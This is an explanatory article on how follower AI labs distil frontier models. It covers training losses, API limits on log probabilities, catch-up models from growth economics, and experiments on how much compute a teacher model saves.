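# Distillation from frontier AI models: how follower labs learn from leaders, and whether they can overtake them

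## What distillation is and how a follower lab uses it

In machine learning, distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another. The model that produces the outputs is the teacher, and the model trained on them is the student. The teacher is usually stronger, and the student gains some of its abilities with much less computing power than it would need to develop them alone. The technique is the same whether a company distils its own large model into a small one or distils a competitor's model, with or without permission. If the company breaks the competitor's terms or gains access by deception, this is unauthorised distillation, which companies and officials often call a "distillation attack".

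Distillation has become contentious because AI developers have very unequal resources. At any given time, a few developers, called frontier labs or leaders, have the most capable models. Follower labs have less capable models and usually much less compute. But the leaders sell access to their models through APIs, which let software send requests to a model and receive its outputs, so a follower can buy outputs from the model it is trying to match. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has accused the Chinese labs DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this fraudulently and on a large scale. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an essay in the language-model training newsletter Interconnects, takes the accusation as its starting point and questions whether distillation is a crucial factor in those labs' results.

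### How a language model is trained

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. During pretraining, which has traditionally used most of the compute, the model learns to make these predictions from text that often runs to trillions of tokens. The pretrained model has broad knowledge but doesn't reliably answer questions or follow instructions.

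Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model that habit. The model trains on a far smaller set of prompts paired with good answers, and learns to reproduce the answers. A teacher model most obviously saves effort at this stage, because it can write the answers that people would otherwise have to write.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The score can come from a reward model, a second network trained on preference data (pairs of answers with the better one labelled). Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as comparing a result with the known solution or running a program against tests. Reasoning models write out their working, called a reasoning trace, before the final answer. Their developers typically fine-tune them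 on example traces and then apply RLVR, according to *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (2026).

### Matching probabilities and copying text

The word "distillation" comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), in which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean tried to compress large models into small ones that were cheaper to run. They saw that the probabilities a good model gives to wrong answers contain information. Given a picture of a BMW, an image classifier gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but still one many times larger than "carrot" gets, and those ratios reflect what it has learned about how things resemble each other. So they trained the small model to match the large model's whole probability distribution, in addition to the correct label.

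Since the interesting probabilities are often minuscule, they first flattened the distribution with a temperature T. If z(i) is the model's raw score for answer i, then its probability is

q(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σⱼ exp(z(j)/T)

and a higher T moves probability from the favourite to the other answers. On a standard test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one, trained the ordinary way, made 146. The same small network made 74 when it also had to match the large one's softened probabilities. In a stranger version of the experiment, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the images they used to train the student. After they corrected one bias term, the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. They chose the correction by looking at test performance, which flatters the figure somewhat, but the student can only have learned about 3s from the probability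 that the teacher gave to "3" when it looked at other digits.

Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, carried the method over to machine translation and set out the two options that matter for language models. Write q(w | c) for the teacher's probability of the next token w given the context c, and p(w | c) for the student's. Training minimises a loss, a number that measures how far the student is from its target. Matching the full distribution uses

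loss = −Σ q(w | c) · log p(w | c), summed over every token w in the vocabulary

while training on generated text uses

loss = −log p(y | c), where y is the one token the teacher actually wrote.

In both cases the losses at each position in the text add up to the total.

Suppose the context is "The soup was too" and the vocabulary has only three words. The probabilities are invented, and the losses use natural logarithms.

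| | Teacher | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "hot" | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| "salty" | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| "loud" | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Loss against the full distribution | | 0.82 | 1.41 |
| Loss when only "hot" is visible | | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Student B gives soup a higher probability of being "loud" than "salty". The first loss penalises this heavily, but the second is the same for both students. The second loss would also fall to zero for a student that put all its probability on "hot", so it trains the student to be more certain than the teacher.

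A follower lab can learn more about the teacher's probabilities by sampling the same prompt repeatedly. Over a thousand samples, the teacher would write "hot" about 600 times and "salty" about 350. Kim and Rush note that the loss computed from sampled text equals, on average, the loss computed from the teacher's full probabilities. But long answers can take a vast number of forms, so the samples a lab pays for capture only a small part of the teacher's distribution. In Kim and Rush's experiments, a single output accounted on average for 1.3% of the teacher's total probability when translating from German and 2.3% when translating from Thai.

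In practice, losing this information hurts the student less than the example suggests. For English-to-German translation, students trained on the teacher's finished translations did better than students trained to match its word probabilities, and for Thai to English the two did about equally well. In *Pre-training Distillation for Large Language Models*, Peng, Lv and colleagues (2024) kept only the teacher's most probable tokens at each position. Keeping 50 worked best, but keeping just one still produced a better student than ordinary pretraining.

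Most people now use "distillation" more loosely, to mean any training on a stronger model's text. Interconnects suggests that "synthetic data" would describe it better.

### Why an API allows only the looser form

API customers mostly lack the access needed to match the full distribution. According to OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion*, that interface returns log probabilities for at most 20 candidate tokens at each position, and support for such options differs between models. Twenty is a small part of a vocabulary that can run to 150,000 tokens, but the results of Peng and colleagues suggest it might be enough to be useful. A bigger obstacle is that the strongest models tend not to return even these. A user's post on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message stating that reasoning models do not support the feature.

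Other providers have also limited access to log probabilities. Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* advertised log probabilities for between 1 and 20 alternative tokens per step. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a thread on Google's forum, a developer called J_Kvt asked why newer models returned none. A reply said this was intended for the whole 3.X series, though the thread doesn't show whether the person replying works for Google. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes an interface that ignores requests for log probabilities, but the page covers only the layer that lets OpenAI's software connect to Claude.

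Even if the API returned more information, two obstacles would remain. First, the standard methods need the teacher and student to share a vocabulary, but models from different companies usually split text into tokens differently. Researchers have developed ways around this mismatch, according to *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026), but those still need the teacher's probabilities. Second, some of the best methods use the teacher to score text that the student wrote, whereas OpenAI's interface returns probabilities for the text its own model writes.

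A model's owner faces none of this. Google trained the smaller Gemma 2 models on a larger teacher's token probabilities, using the first loss above, according to *Gemma 2* (2024). It did something similar for the cheaper Gemini 2.5 models (Flash size and smaller), but stored only the probabilities of the teacher's top tokens to save space, according to a set of notes on *Gemini 2.5*. Peng and colleagues calculated that complete distributions for 100 billion tokens of training text would fill 58.6 petabytes, which truncation cut to about 15 terabytes. In a passage quoted by Interconnects, Anthropic also said that frontier labs routinely distill their own models into cheaper versions for customers. Leaders therefore use distillation heavily, and in a richer form than followers can.

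### A follower's pipeline

The looser form became cheap and common in March 2023. *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani et al., 2023) started with 175 human-written examples and used an OpenAI model to generate 52,000 similar instructions with answers for under $500. Fine-tuning a small version of LLaMA, which Meta had already pretrained, on these examples took three hours on eight GPUs and cost less than $100. In a blind comparison, the five student authors preferred Alpaca's answers 90 times and the OpenAI model's 89 times. Later that month, LMSYS spent about $300 fine-tuning LLaMA on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. With GPT-4 as the judge, the resulting chatbot, *Vicuna* (2023), got 92% of ChatGPT's total score, in an evaluation that its developers called non-scientific.

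These prices leave out pretraining. LMSYS lists 82,000 GPU-hours for the LLaMA model that Alpaca started from, compared with 24 for Alpaca's fine-tuning. The students also had clear weaknesses. Alpaca often made up facts, and Vicuna was poor at reasoning and mathematics.

Distillation is more elaborate for reasoning models. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments on how to build the training data. Their teachers were open-weight models, whose parameters and reasoning traces are available to anyone, whereas a lab that distils a closed model often sees only a summary of its reasoning, or nothing at all.

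The lab starts by choosing prompts, which can come from people (forum posts, programming contests), from a model, or from a model that turns existing documents into questions. Guha and colleagues tried 27 sources of coding questions, 21 of mathematics and 14 of science, built 31,600 examples from each, and fine-tuned a copy of the same small student model on each set. The student trained on the best coding source averaged 27.5 on coding benchmarks, while the one trained on the weakest source they list averaged 7.0. Using only the best one or two sources also worked better than mixing eight or sixteen for variety.

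Next the lab collects answers from the teacher. Guha and colleagues sampled many answers to each question, which let them enlarge a dataset at least sixteenfold and improved the student considerably. They also found that QwQ-32B, from Alibaba's Qwen team, was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1, even though it scored lower on the target benchmarks. If this holds more widely, a follower may not need outputs from the best model.

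Labs then filter the data, commonly by discarding answers that fail a test, that disagree with the majority, or that another model judges wrong. Guha and colleagues tried many such methods, and none gave a significant improvement. Filtering the questions did help, for instance by keeping those that a model rated as difficult.

Fine-tuning on the result is the simplest step and uses the second loss above. With 1.2 million examples, QwQ-32B as the teacher and no reinforcement learning, the final 7-billion-parameter student scored 53% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. That was 15.3 percentage points higher than a student of the same size that DeepSeek had distilled from R1.

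A lab that wants a top model would still go on to reinforcement learning, where the teacher's text is much less useful because the student has to learn from its own attempts. Interconnects points out that generating those attempts takes most of this stage's compute, and that another model's generations can't replace them. The teacher can still supply cold-start data, which are example solutions that give the student some initial success. Without them, a weak model may fail every attempt at a hard problem, so all its attempts get the same score and training has nothing to reinforce.

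Researchers are trying to narrow this gap between the student's own writing and the teacher's. *SODA* (2026) describes one approach, generative adversarial distillation, in which a second network learns to score the teacher's answers above the student's, and the student trains to raise its score. This method needs only the teacher's text, but the student still has to generate answers during training.

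### Other uses of a teacher

Interconnects' *The distillation panic* lists uses for a teacher model besides writing answers, including supplying preference data and checking answers for reinforcement learning. To supply preference data, the teacher picks the better of two answers. For reinforcement learning, it grades the student's attempts, which is most valuable where no automatic check exists. A program can verify a sum but not an essay, so the lab gives the teacher a rubric and trains the student on its marks. Anthropic's complaint against DeepSeek includes this kind of grading.

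Teachers also demonstrate how to use tools. An agent that books a flight or repairs a program has to choose a long series of actions, and a record of a strong model's actions can serve as training data. In *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), a frontier model rewrites a small web-browsing agent's responses instead of writing its own, so the training text stays close to the student's style.

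The least visible use is cleaning raw data. Interconnects gives the example of olmOCR, a model that converts PDFs into clean text. A lab can use a GPT model to create a first batch of examples, train a small converter on them, run the converter over a mass of documents, and pretrain a new model on the result. Interconnects leaves open whether that final model is distilled from GPT. Very little of GPT's writing may reach the new model, but the model still depended on GPT, and it is hard to say how much.

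### What the evidence has to settle

The main question is whether followers' efficiency depends on leaders continuing to scale up. If it does, followers will keep gaining capabilities behind the frontier but won't overtake the leaders, and they would slow down if the leaders did. The investor Kevin Xu, quoted in Interconnects, takes roughly this view, arguing that labs that rely on distillation to get close to the frontier will never learn the techniques they need for an outright lead. Interconnects itself describes overtaking as unlikely but possible, since good data and fast iteration can sometimes make a student model better than its teacher.

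No single kind of evidence is enough to answer this. Economic theory can give the conditions under which an imitator stays behind or pulls ahead. Controlled experiments can measure how much compute a teacher saves and whether students surpass their teachers, though usually at a much smaller scale than frontier training. The allegations concern the labs that matter most, but they come largely from competitors, so they are best checked against the followers' own technical documents and statistical tests of their models' writing. Measured gaps in capability show whether followers are catching up, but not why. Attempts to restrict access to teacher models are the closest to a direct test, because a follower that depends on those models should fall further behind when it loses access.

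## Theory: when imitation lags and when it can overtake

Economists modelled imitation long before AI labs existed, mostly to explain why some poor countries catch up with rich ones and others don't. Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, wanted to explain why better-educated American farmers took up new techniques sooner. They assumed that the technology in use improves faster the further it is behind the level it would reach if every new technique spread instantly. Later economists, including Benhabib and Spiegel in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion* (2002), replaced that theoretical level with the leading country's technology. The same equations can describe a follower lab and a leader.

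### A follower that only copies

Let T be the leader's level and A the follower's, both measured in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for the efficiency of the methods used. The leader grows at a rate g, and the follower closes its distance to the leader at a rate f:

dT/dt = g·T

dA/dt = f·(T − A)

Both are continuous rates per year. If f is 0.8 and the leader stopped improving, the follower would close 55% of the distance in a year. It would start at a pace that would close 80%, but slow down as the distance shrank.

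To see where this leads, take the ratio A/T, which changes at the rate

d(A/T)/dt = f − (f + g)·(A/T)

The ratio rises when it is small and falls when it is large, so it settles where the right-hand side is zero:

A/T = f/(f + g), which is the same as T/A = 1 + g/f

From then on the follower grows exactly as fast as the leader and stays the same multiple behind. The time lag L is how long ago the leader stood where the follower stands now. In that time the leader has grown by a factor of e^(gL), which must equal T/A, so

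L = ln(1 + g/f)/g

The table gives the results for f = 0.8. The numbers are only an illustration and don't describe any particular lab.

| Leader's growth in effective compute | g | Leader's level as a multiple of the follower's | Time lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year | 2.30 | 3.9 | 7 months |
| 3.2-fold a year | 1.15 | 2.4 | 9 months |
| Twofold a year | 0.69 | 1.9 | 11 months |

Halving g, from the first row to the second, brings the follower closer in level but leaves it further behind in time, because the leader took longer to cover the smaller gap. If leaders slow down, an analyst who measures the gap in level could therefore correctly report that it is narrowing, while one who measures it in time correctly reports that it is widening.

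If the leader stops improving, the follower approaches its level but never passes it, because the closer it gets, the less there is left to copy. Starting 3.9 times behind, the follower would reach 67% of the leader's level after one year, 85% after two and 93% after three.

Nelson and Phelps also considered a simpler model in which the follower is always a fixed time behind. With a lag of seven months, halving g would cut the leader's advantage from 3.9 times to 2.0 without changing the lag. They found this model less realistic, because the delay should depend on how profitable the unused techniques are. For AI, though, part of the delay is probably fixed. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that a lab that immediately knew how to reproduce a rival's new model would still have to train its own, which might take three months.

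### When the follower also makes progress of its own

Real followers do research and buy chips as well as copying. Suppose that these efforts alone would make the follower grow at a rate r:

dA/dt = r·A + f·(T − A)

As long as r is below g, the same steps as before give

T/A = 1 + (g − r)/f

If r equals g, the follower gradually catches up with the leader. If r is greater than g, it overtakes. The value of f doesn't affect which of these happens, because the copying term is zero when A equals T, so only the follower's own progress can take it past the leader. Better copying can still make the gap very small.

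Suppose the follower's own efforts would triple its effective compute every year (r = 1.10), while f is still 0.8 and the leader still grows tenfold a year. The leader then settles at 2.5 times the follower's level, about five months ahead. If the leader slows to doubling every year and the follower's own efforts don't change, the follower overtakes it after about 14 months. If the leader stops completely, the follower overtakes it after about seven months.

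*Agreements Have a Clock*, a 2026 paper on how to verify agreements to restrain AI development, uses a model of this type in which the follower starts six months behind. It distinguishes the follower's calendar lag (the time lag above) from its catch-up time, which is how long the leader could halt and still be ahead. In the example with r = 1.10, the calendar lag is five months and the catch-up time is seven. For the follower that only copies, the calendar lag is seven months but the catch-up time is infinite. So two followers with similar calendar lags can pose very different threats to a leader considering a pause.

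The effect of a shortage of power, chips or capital depends on whose growth it limits. If a lack of grid connections holds the leader to doubling every year while the follower can still find power and keeps tripling, the follower overtakes. If investors instead lose interest in AI everywhere and both g and r halve, the leader's advantage falls from 2.5 times to about 1.8 times and stays there. A chip shortage that mainly affects the follower lowers r and widens the gap. A slowdown at the frontier therefore helps followers narrow the gap, but they overtake only if they have a source of growth that the slowdown doesn't affect.

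Outsiders can't easily tell how large r is, because a follower with access to a leader's models could improve quickly by inventing a lot or by copying a lot, and its benchmark scores would look the same.

Epoch AI doubts that labs with much less compute can out-innovate the leaders. It sees three ways for them to make up for the shortage: finding better methods and data, reproducing the leaders' innovations, and training on the leaders' outputs. Only finding better methods and data of their own could put them ahead. The shortage may help them do this, since it gives them good reason to try risky ideas that would save a lot of compute, whereas a failed experiment at the scale of a frontier run is very expensive. But testing ideas also takes compute, and some innovations save more of it at larger scales. Modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google,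 which had plenty of compute.

The leader's better models may also help it grow faster. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, each lab's research speeds up as its models improve, so g and r aren't fixed, and the lab with the better models also has an advantage in research. Epoch AI expects a similar effect within a few years and thinks it could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stays the same.

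A new technology can let a follower overtake the leader. Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon (1993), in *Leapfrogging in International Competition*, modelled a technology that is eventually better than the old one but at first is worse for anyone with long experience of the old one. The leading country has no reason to switch, but the lagging country does because its wages are lower and it has little experience to give up. It overtakes the leader once it has learned to use the new technology well. Their example is the eighteenth-century Dutch, who were rich from shipping, banking and trade and left cotton spinning to the somewhat poorer English.

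It isn't clear that this would happen in AI. In the model, what one firm learns benefits every firm in the country equally, so no firm gains by adopting the new technology early. An AI lab keeps much of what it learns to itself, and a rich one can afford to work on the old and new approaches at the same time. Reasoning models were a big enough change to give followers this kind of opening, but a leader introduced them.

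### Copying may not stay equally easy

So far f has been constant. In Barro and Sala-i-Martin (1995), in *Technological Diffusion, Convergence, and Growth*, copying is cheaper than innovation only "over some range", and its cost tends to rise as the follower catches up, presumably because the easiest things get copied first. Benhabib and Spiegel write the cost of copying one more product as η·B^σ, where B is the number of products the follower has as a fraction of the leader's, and σ sets how steeply the cost climbs. If P is what the follower can spend on copying for each product it already has, B settles at

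B = (P/(η·g))^(1/σ)

A slower leader still means a smaller gap, but how much smaller depends on σ. If σ is 1, halving g doubles B, unless the follower runs out of things to copy first. If σ is 3, halving g raises B by only 26%.

A teacher's outputs don't get more expensive as the student improves, so rising costs would have to come from elsewhere. One likely source is reinforcement learning, which a lab needs to get near the frontier and where a teacher's text helps much less than in fine-tuning. If so, f is high for a lab that is far behind and much lower for one that has nearly caught up.

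It could also be low for a lab that is too far behind. In the Nelson and Phelps equation, copying adds f·(T/A − 1) to the follower's growth rate. This term has no upper limit, so even a follower that starts very far behind eventually keeps pace. Benhabib and Spiegel compare this with a logistic version, in which copying adds f·(1 − A/T) and so never contributes more than f. The follower then keeps pace only if f + r exceeds g, and otherwise falls further behind.

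The choice of equation matters a great deal when AI advances this quickly. In the original model, the follower above, with f = 0.8 and its own efforts tripling its effective compute each year, stays 2.5 times behind a leader growing tenfold a year. In the logistic version, the same follower keeps falling further behind, and its own efforts would need to deliver growth of about 4.5-fold a year for it to keep up.

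Benhabib and Spiegel tested the two versions on the productivity of 84 countries between 1960 and 1995 and found that the logistic one fit the data better. They estimated that a country's adults needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling in 1960 for its productivity to grow as fast as that of the United States. Of the 27 countries below that threshold, 22 had slower productivity growth than the United States over the next 35 years. National productivity is a distant analogy for language models, but student models also need some capacity to absorb what they copy. Epoch AI notes that capabilities become much harder to distil as the student model gets smaller.

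Some evidence suggests that AI developers improve faster where they are further behind. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) compares how far each developer trailed its best rival in a category of tasks with how much its next release improved in that category. The coefficient is 0.48, so a developer that trailed by ten points more than another tended to improve by about five points more. The relationship was strongest among weaker models. This fits the catch-up equation, but copying need not be the cause. A developer may work harder on its weaknesses, and if a low score was partly bad luck, the next one will tend to be higher. The coefficient is per release, so it can't be used directly as a yearly f.

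Benhabib and Spiegel also ask how a follower should divide its researchers between copying and inventing. In a simple version of their model, it should put everyone on copying while f·(T/A − 1) is greater than r, then move everyone to inventing. With f = 0.8 and r = 1.10, the switch comes when the leader is about 2.4 times ahead. On this view, a lab that relies heavily on distillation today may be making a sensible choice for its position. Kevin Xu's objection to relying on distillation is in effect that such a lab can't make the switch, whereas the model assumes that it can, with no loss of skill from the years spent copying.

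### Cheaper training helps both sides

Followers also benefit from general progress, as chips get cheaper and training methods improve. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates this into two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less over time. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance over time. A small lab can therefore afford to match last year's frontier models, but by then the leader has used its larger budget to train better ones.

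They illustrate this with a large investor, a medium-sized company and an individual, who each spend a constant amount and benefit equally from each improvement. The large investor reaches a new capability first, then the company, and finally the individual, by which time the other two have moved well beyond it. Dropping these simplifying assumptions mostly favours the leader. Large investors have increased their spending faster than anyone else. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. Leaders have also stopped publishing many of their methods.

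A method that makes everyone's compute three times as effective doesn't narrow a tenfold gap between leader and follower. Epoch AI argues that to close the gap, a follower needs something that helps it more than it helps the leader. Distillation is a good candidate, because a leader can distil its own models into smaller ones but has no stronger model to learn from. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation narrows a tenfold gap severalfold but doesn't close it.

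Pilz and colleagues describe how followers can catch up without any such advantage when performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a bigger budget now brings almost no improvement. The ceiling can also be practical, because a voice-controlled device that needs to recognise only a few commands gains nothing from a larger vocabulary. Even without a ceiling, the leader's advantage can shrink if each extra unit of compute brings a smaller improvement than the last.

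*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) is more optimistic about what it calls "meek" models. It assumes that improvements in hardware and methods are available to every developer, and predicts that they will let meek models catch up with the frontier. If leaders keep their discoveries secret, catching up could take much longer, but the paper still predicts that it will happen eventually if some progress is shared.

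A single scale of capability also works poorly when tasks have ceilings. A follower can be level with the leader at summarising documents, where both are good enough, and far behind at running a research project. It can even be ahead on some tasks. Pilz and colleagues mention small models that beat GPT-4 in niches such as finance while doing much worse on general benchmarks. Since A and T have separate values for each task, whether followers can overtake has to be answered task by task, and an average can hide how followers do on the tasks that matter most.

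### Who pays for the frontier

All these calculations treat the leader's growth as given, but the leader has to pay for it. Benhabib and Spiegel argue that people will pay to innovate only if copying also costs something or innovating brings some advantage. Otherwise, they could wait for technology to reach them for free. Barro and Sala-i-Martin find that when intellectual property rights are poorly defined, leaders have too little incentive to invent and followers have too much incentive to copy.

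Just Security makes the same argument about AI policy, saying that Chinese labs erode the economic foundation of American leadership when they extract capabilities without paying for the compute, engineering and safety work behind them. If that is right, distillation could eventually slow the progress it depends on. In the model, f would rise and g would then fall, so followers would be very close to a frontier that hardly moves.

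The catch-up model gives a rough sense of how this could happen. Suppose a leader needs its seven-month head start to earn back what it spends, and better distillation doubles f from 0.8 to 1.6. If the leader still grows tenfold a year and the follower makes no progress of its own, the lag drops to under five months. To get its seven months back, the leader would have to slow its growth to about 1.2-fold a year. This calculation exaggerates the problem, because slower growth would also cost less. A leader can also profit from more than its head start. Pilz and colleagues point out that it may keep customers by building its models into products they already use, and that in fields such as trading or law even a slightly better model can be worth a lot.

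A leader can also respond by making itself harder to copy. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a developer that chooses its licence fee and how open to make its model, knowing that a competitor will arrive later. Openness makes the model cheaper for customers to adapt, but it can also make the competitor's model easier to use. However, customers who get used to adapting the first developer's model have a reason to stay with it. The paper is about openness in general, but a lab deciding how much of a model's reasoning to show faces a similar choice, since showing more can help both its customers and a follower. If leaders respond to copying by revealing less, f falls.

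So far, copying hasn't visibly discouraged investment. Epoch AI says the construction of American data centres is larger than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme were at their peaks, though nobody knows how much more companies would have spent if their models were harder to copy. Copying also doesn't spare followers the expense of research. Research is the main reason AI companies aren't yet profitable, according to Epoch AI, and the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs.

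## Experiments on how much compute a teacher saves

The best-known experiment is in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper in which the Chinese lab DeepSeek introduced R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek used R1 to teach six smaller open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families, fine-tuning them on about 800,000 samples that R1 had generated. It did not also train the students with reinforcement learning, although it thought that doing so could improve them substantially.

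DeepSeek also tested whether a small model could do as well without a teacher. It took the 32-billion-parameter (32B) Qwen model that one of the students had started from and trained it with large-scale reinforcement learning instead. The run lasted more than 10,000 steps. At each step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, so it wrote over five million answers in total, each up to 32,768 tokens long.

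The scores below are percentages of correct answers. MATH is a set of competition problems, mostly easier than those in the AIME mathematics competition. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (the teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
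| Qwen 14B, distilled | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The distilled 32B model beat the 32B reinforcement learning model on all three benchmarks, by 26 points on AIME but only 3 on MATH, where both scored close to the maximum. Even the distilled 7B model beat the 32B reinforcement learning model on AIME and MATH, though not on GPQA.

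Smaller students score lower, especially on the hardest problems. The 1.5B student scores 10 points lower than the 32B student on MATH, 28 points lower on GPQA and 44 points lower on AIME. The true effect of size on mathematics scores is probably larger, because the 1.5B and 7B students started from Qwen models specialised in mathematics, while the 14B and 32B students started from general ones.

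DeepSeek's reinforcement learning run wasn't unusually weak. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to replicate R1, reports that Open-Reasoner-Zero, another model trained from the same starting point, scored 48.1% on AIME. A lab can also distill a model first and then apply reinforcement learning to it. According to the same survey, Skywork-OR1, which was trained this way from DeepSeek's distilled 32B model, scored 79.7%, about the same as R1.

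DeepSeek doesn't give the computing time for either 32B model, but Alibaba's Qwen team reported it for a similar comparison. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that distillation brought a Qwen3 model to 74.4% on AIME 2024 in 1,800 GPU-hours, while reinforcement learning took 17,920 GPU-hours to reach 67.6%. One reason is that reinforcement learning provides feedback only on whether the final answer was right, even when the response is thousands of tokens long, while a teacher's probabilities provide a target for every token.

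Most followers can't get this tenfold saving. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how the student first trains on text from larger Qwen models, then writes its own answers and learns to match the probabilities that the larger models give to each token. A lab with only API access to its teacher can generally do only the first step.

Both comparisons also start after pretraining, which a teacher's answers don't replace. A common estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens. R1 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and its base model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Epoch AI estimates R1's total at 4 × 10²⁴, which means pretraining took most of the compute.

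Fine-tuning a student takes very little compute by comparison. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's 800,000 samples contain about 4 billion tokens. Training a 32B student on them three times takes about 2.3 × 10²¹ operations, less than a thousandth of what R1's pretraining took. But Alibaba had already pretrained that student, and pretraining a 32B model takes almost as much compute per token as pretraining R1. Distillation saved a compute-intensive reinforcement learning run, but not most of the compute needed to build a model like R1.

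### Who pays for the teacher

In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues tested whether a teacher can also save compute during pretraining. They trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English text. The students learned to match the teacher's full probabilities, which is possible when the same company owns both models.

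They measured performance as the loss on unseen text, where lower is better. If the teacher's loss is L_T, the student's loss L_S is

L_S = L_T + L_T^(−a) · [1 + (L_T/(d·L₀))^(1/h)]^(−b·h) · (U/N^α + V/D^β)^γ

Here N is the number of parameters in the student, D is the number of tokens it trains on, and L₀ is the loss the student would have reached on that many tokens without a teacher. The other letters are positive constants that Busbridge and colleagues fitted to their results. The formula predicts the student's loss to within about 1%.

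The final bracket shrinks toward zero as the student gets bigger or trains on more text. In the formula, a student with unlimited size and data therefore matches its teacher, though some students in the experiments did better. The two factors before the bracket depend on the teacher and grow as L_T falls, so improving the teacher lowers the first term of the formula but raises the second. Past a certain point the rise is larger than the fall, so a stronger teacher produces a worse student.

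This effect is known as the capacity gap. As teachers improved, the students' probabilities differed more from the teachers', which suggests a better teacher is harder to imitate. The teacher's size matters only through its loss, so a small teacher trained for a long time can be as useful as a larger one with the same loss. The best model may therefore not be the best teacher, as Guha and colleagues found with R1 and QwQ-32B.

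With enough text or compute, ordinary pretraining always does at least as well as distillation. It can reach the best result that the model's size allows, whereas distillation does so only with an ideally chosen teacher. Ordinary pretraining needs more compute to catch up when the student is larger. Below that amount, distillation is more efficient if the lab doesn't have to train a teacher just for one student.

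To see how much this condition matters, take the total cost of distillation, which is roughly

6·N·D + 2·N_T·D + 6·N_T·D_T

where N_T is the teacher's number of parameters and D_T is the number of tokens it trained on. The first term is the cost of training the student, the second is the cost of running the teacher on the student's text, and the third is the cost of training the teacher. Busbridge and colleagues use a slightly more exact count. Suppose a student with 1 billion parameters trains on 20 billion tokens, and its teacher has 10 billion parameters and trained on 200 billion.

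| What the lab pays for | Operations | Multiple of the student's own training |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 1 |
| Training the student and running the teacher | 5.2 × 10²⁰ | 4.3 |
| All of this and training the teacher | 1.25 × 10²² | 104 |

The second row roughly describes a follower that buys access through an API. The follower pays whatever the leader charges for running the teacher, while the leader has to recover the cost of training it from all its customers. The third row adds the two companies' costs together. In that case, Busbridge and colleagues found that training the student directly always gives a better result for the same compute. So at least in pretraining, distilling a single student saves compute only because someone else has already trained the teacher.

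Even ignoring the teacher's compute, the benefit of distillation in pretraining can be small. Peng and colleagues trained a 1.9B student on 100 billion tokens with a 9B teacher. The student averaged 38.3 across eight benchmarks, compared with 37.7 without the teacher, an improvement of 1.6%. Mixing in some ordinary training raised the improvement to 3.6%. Both gains are far smaller than the one DeepSeek got by fine-tuning on R1's reasoning.

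### Small students and long reasoning

A capacity gap also appears when students learn from reasoning traces. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned ten Qwen and Llama models on solutions to 7,500 mathematics problems. They trained one version of each student on long traces from a reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, and another on short solutions from an ordinary 32B Qwen model. The table gives the Qwen students' average scores on five mathematics benchmarks.

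| Student | Long traces | Short solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 |
| 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 |
| 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 |
| 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 |
| 14B | 59.2 | 54.3 |
| 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 |

Students with up to 3B parameters did worse when trained on long traces than on short solutions, while the 32B student did much better. The Llama models showed the same pattern with smaller differences. A larger teacher could also be worse for a small student. Switching from a 3B teacher to a 72B one raised the 32B student's score from 53.0 to 59.5 but lowered the 0.5B student's from 20.4 to 16.9. The 3B student scored highest, at 45.9, when trained on one long trace for every four short solutions.

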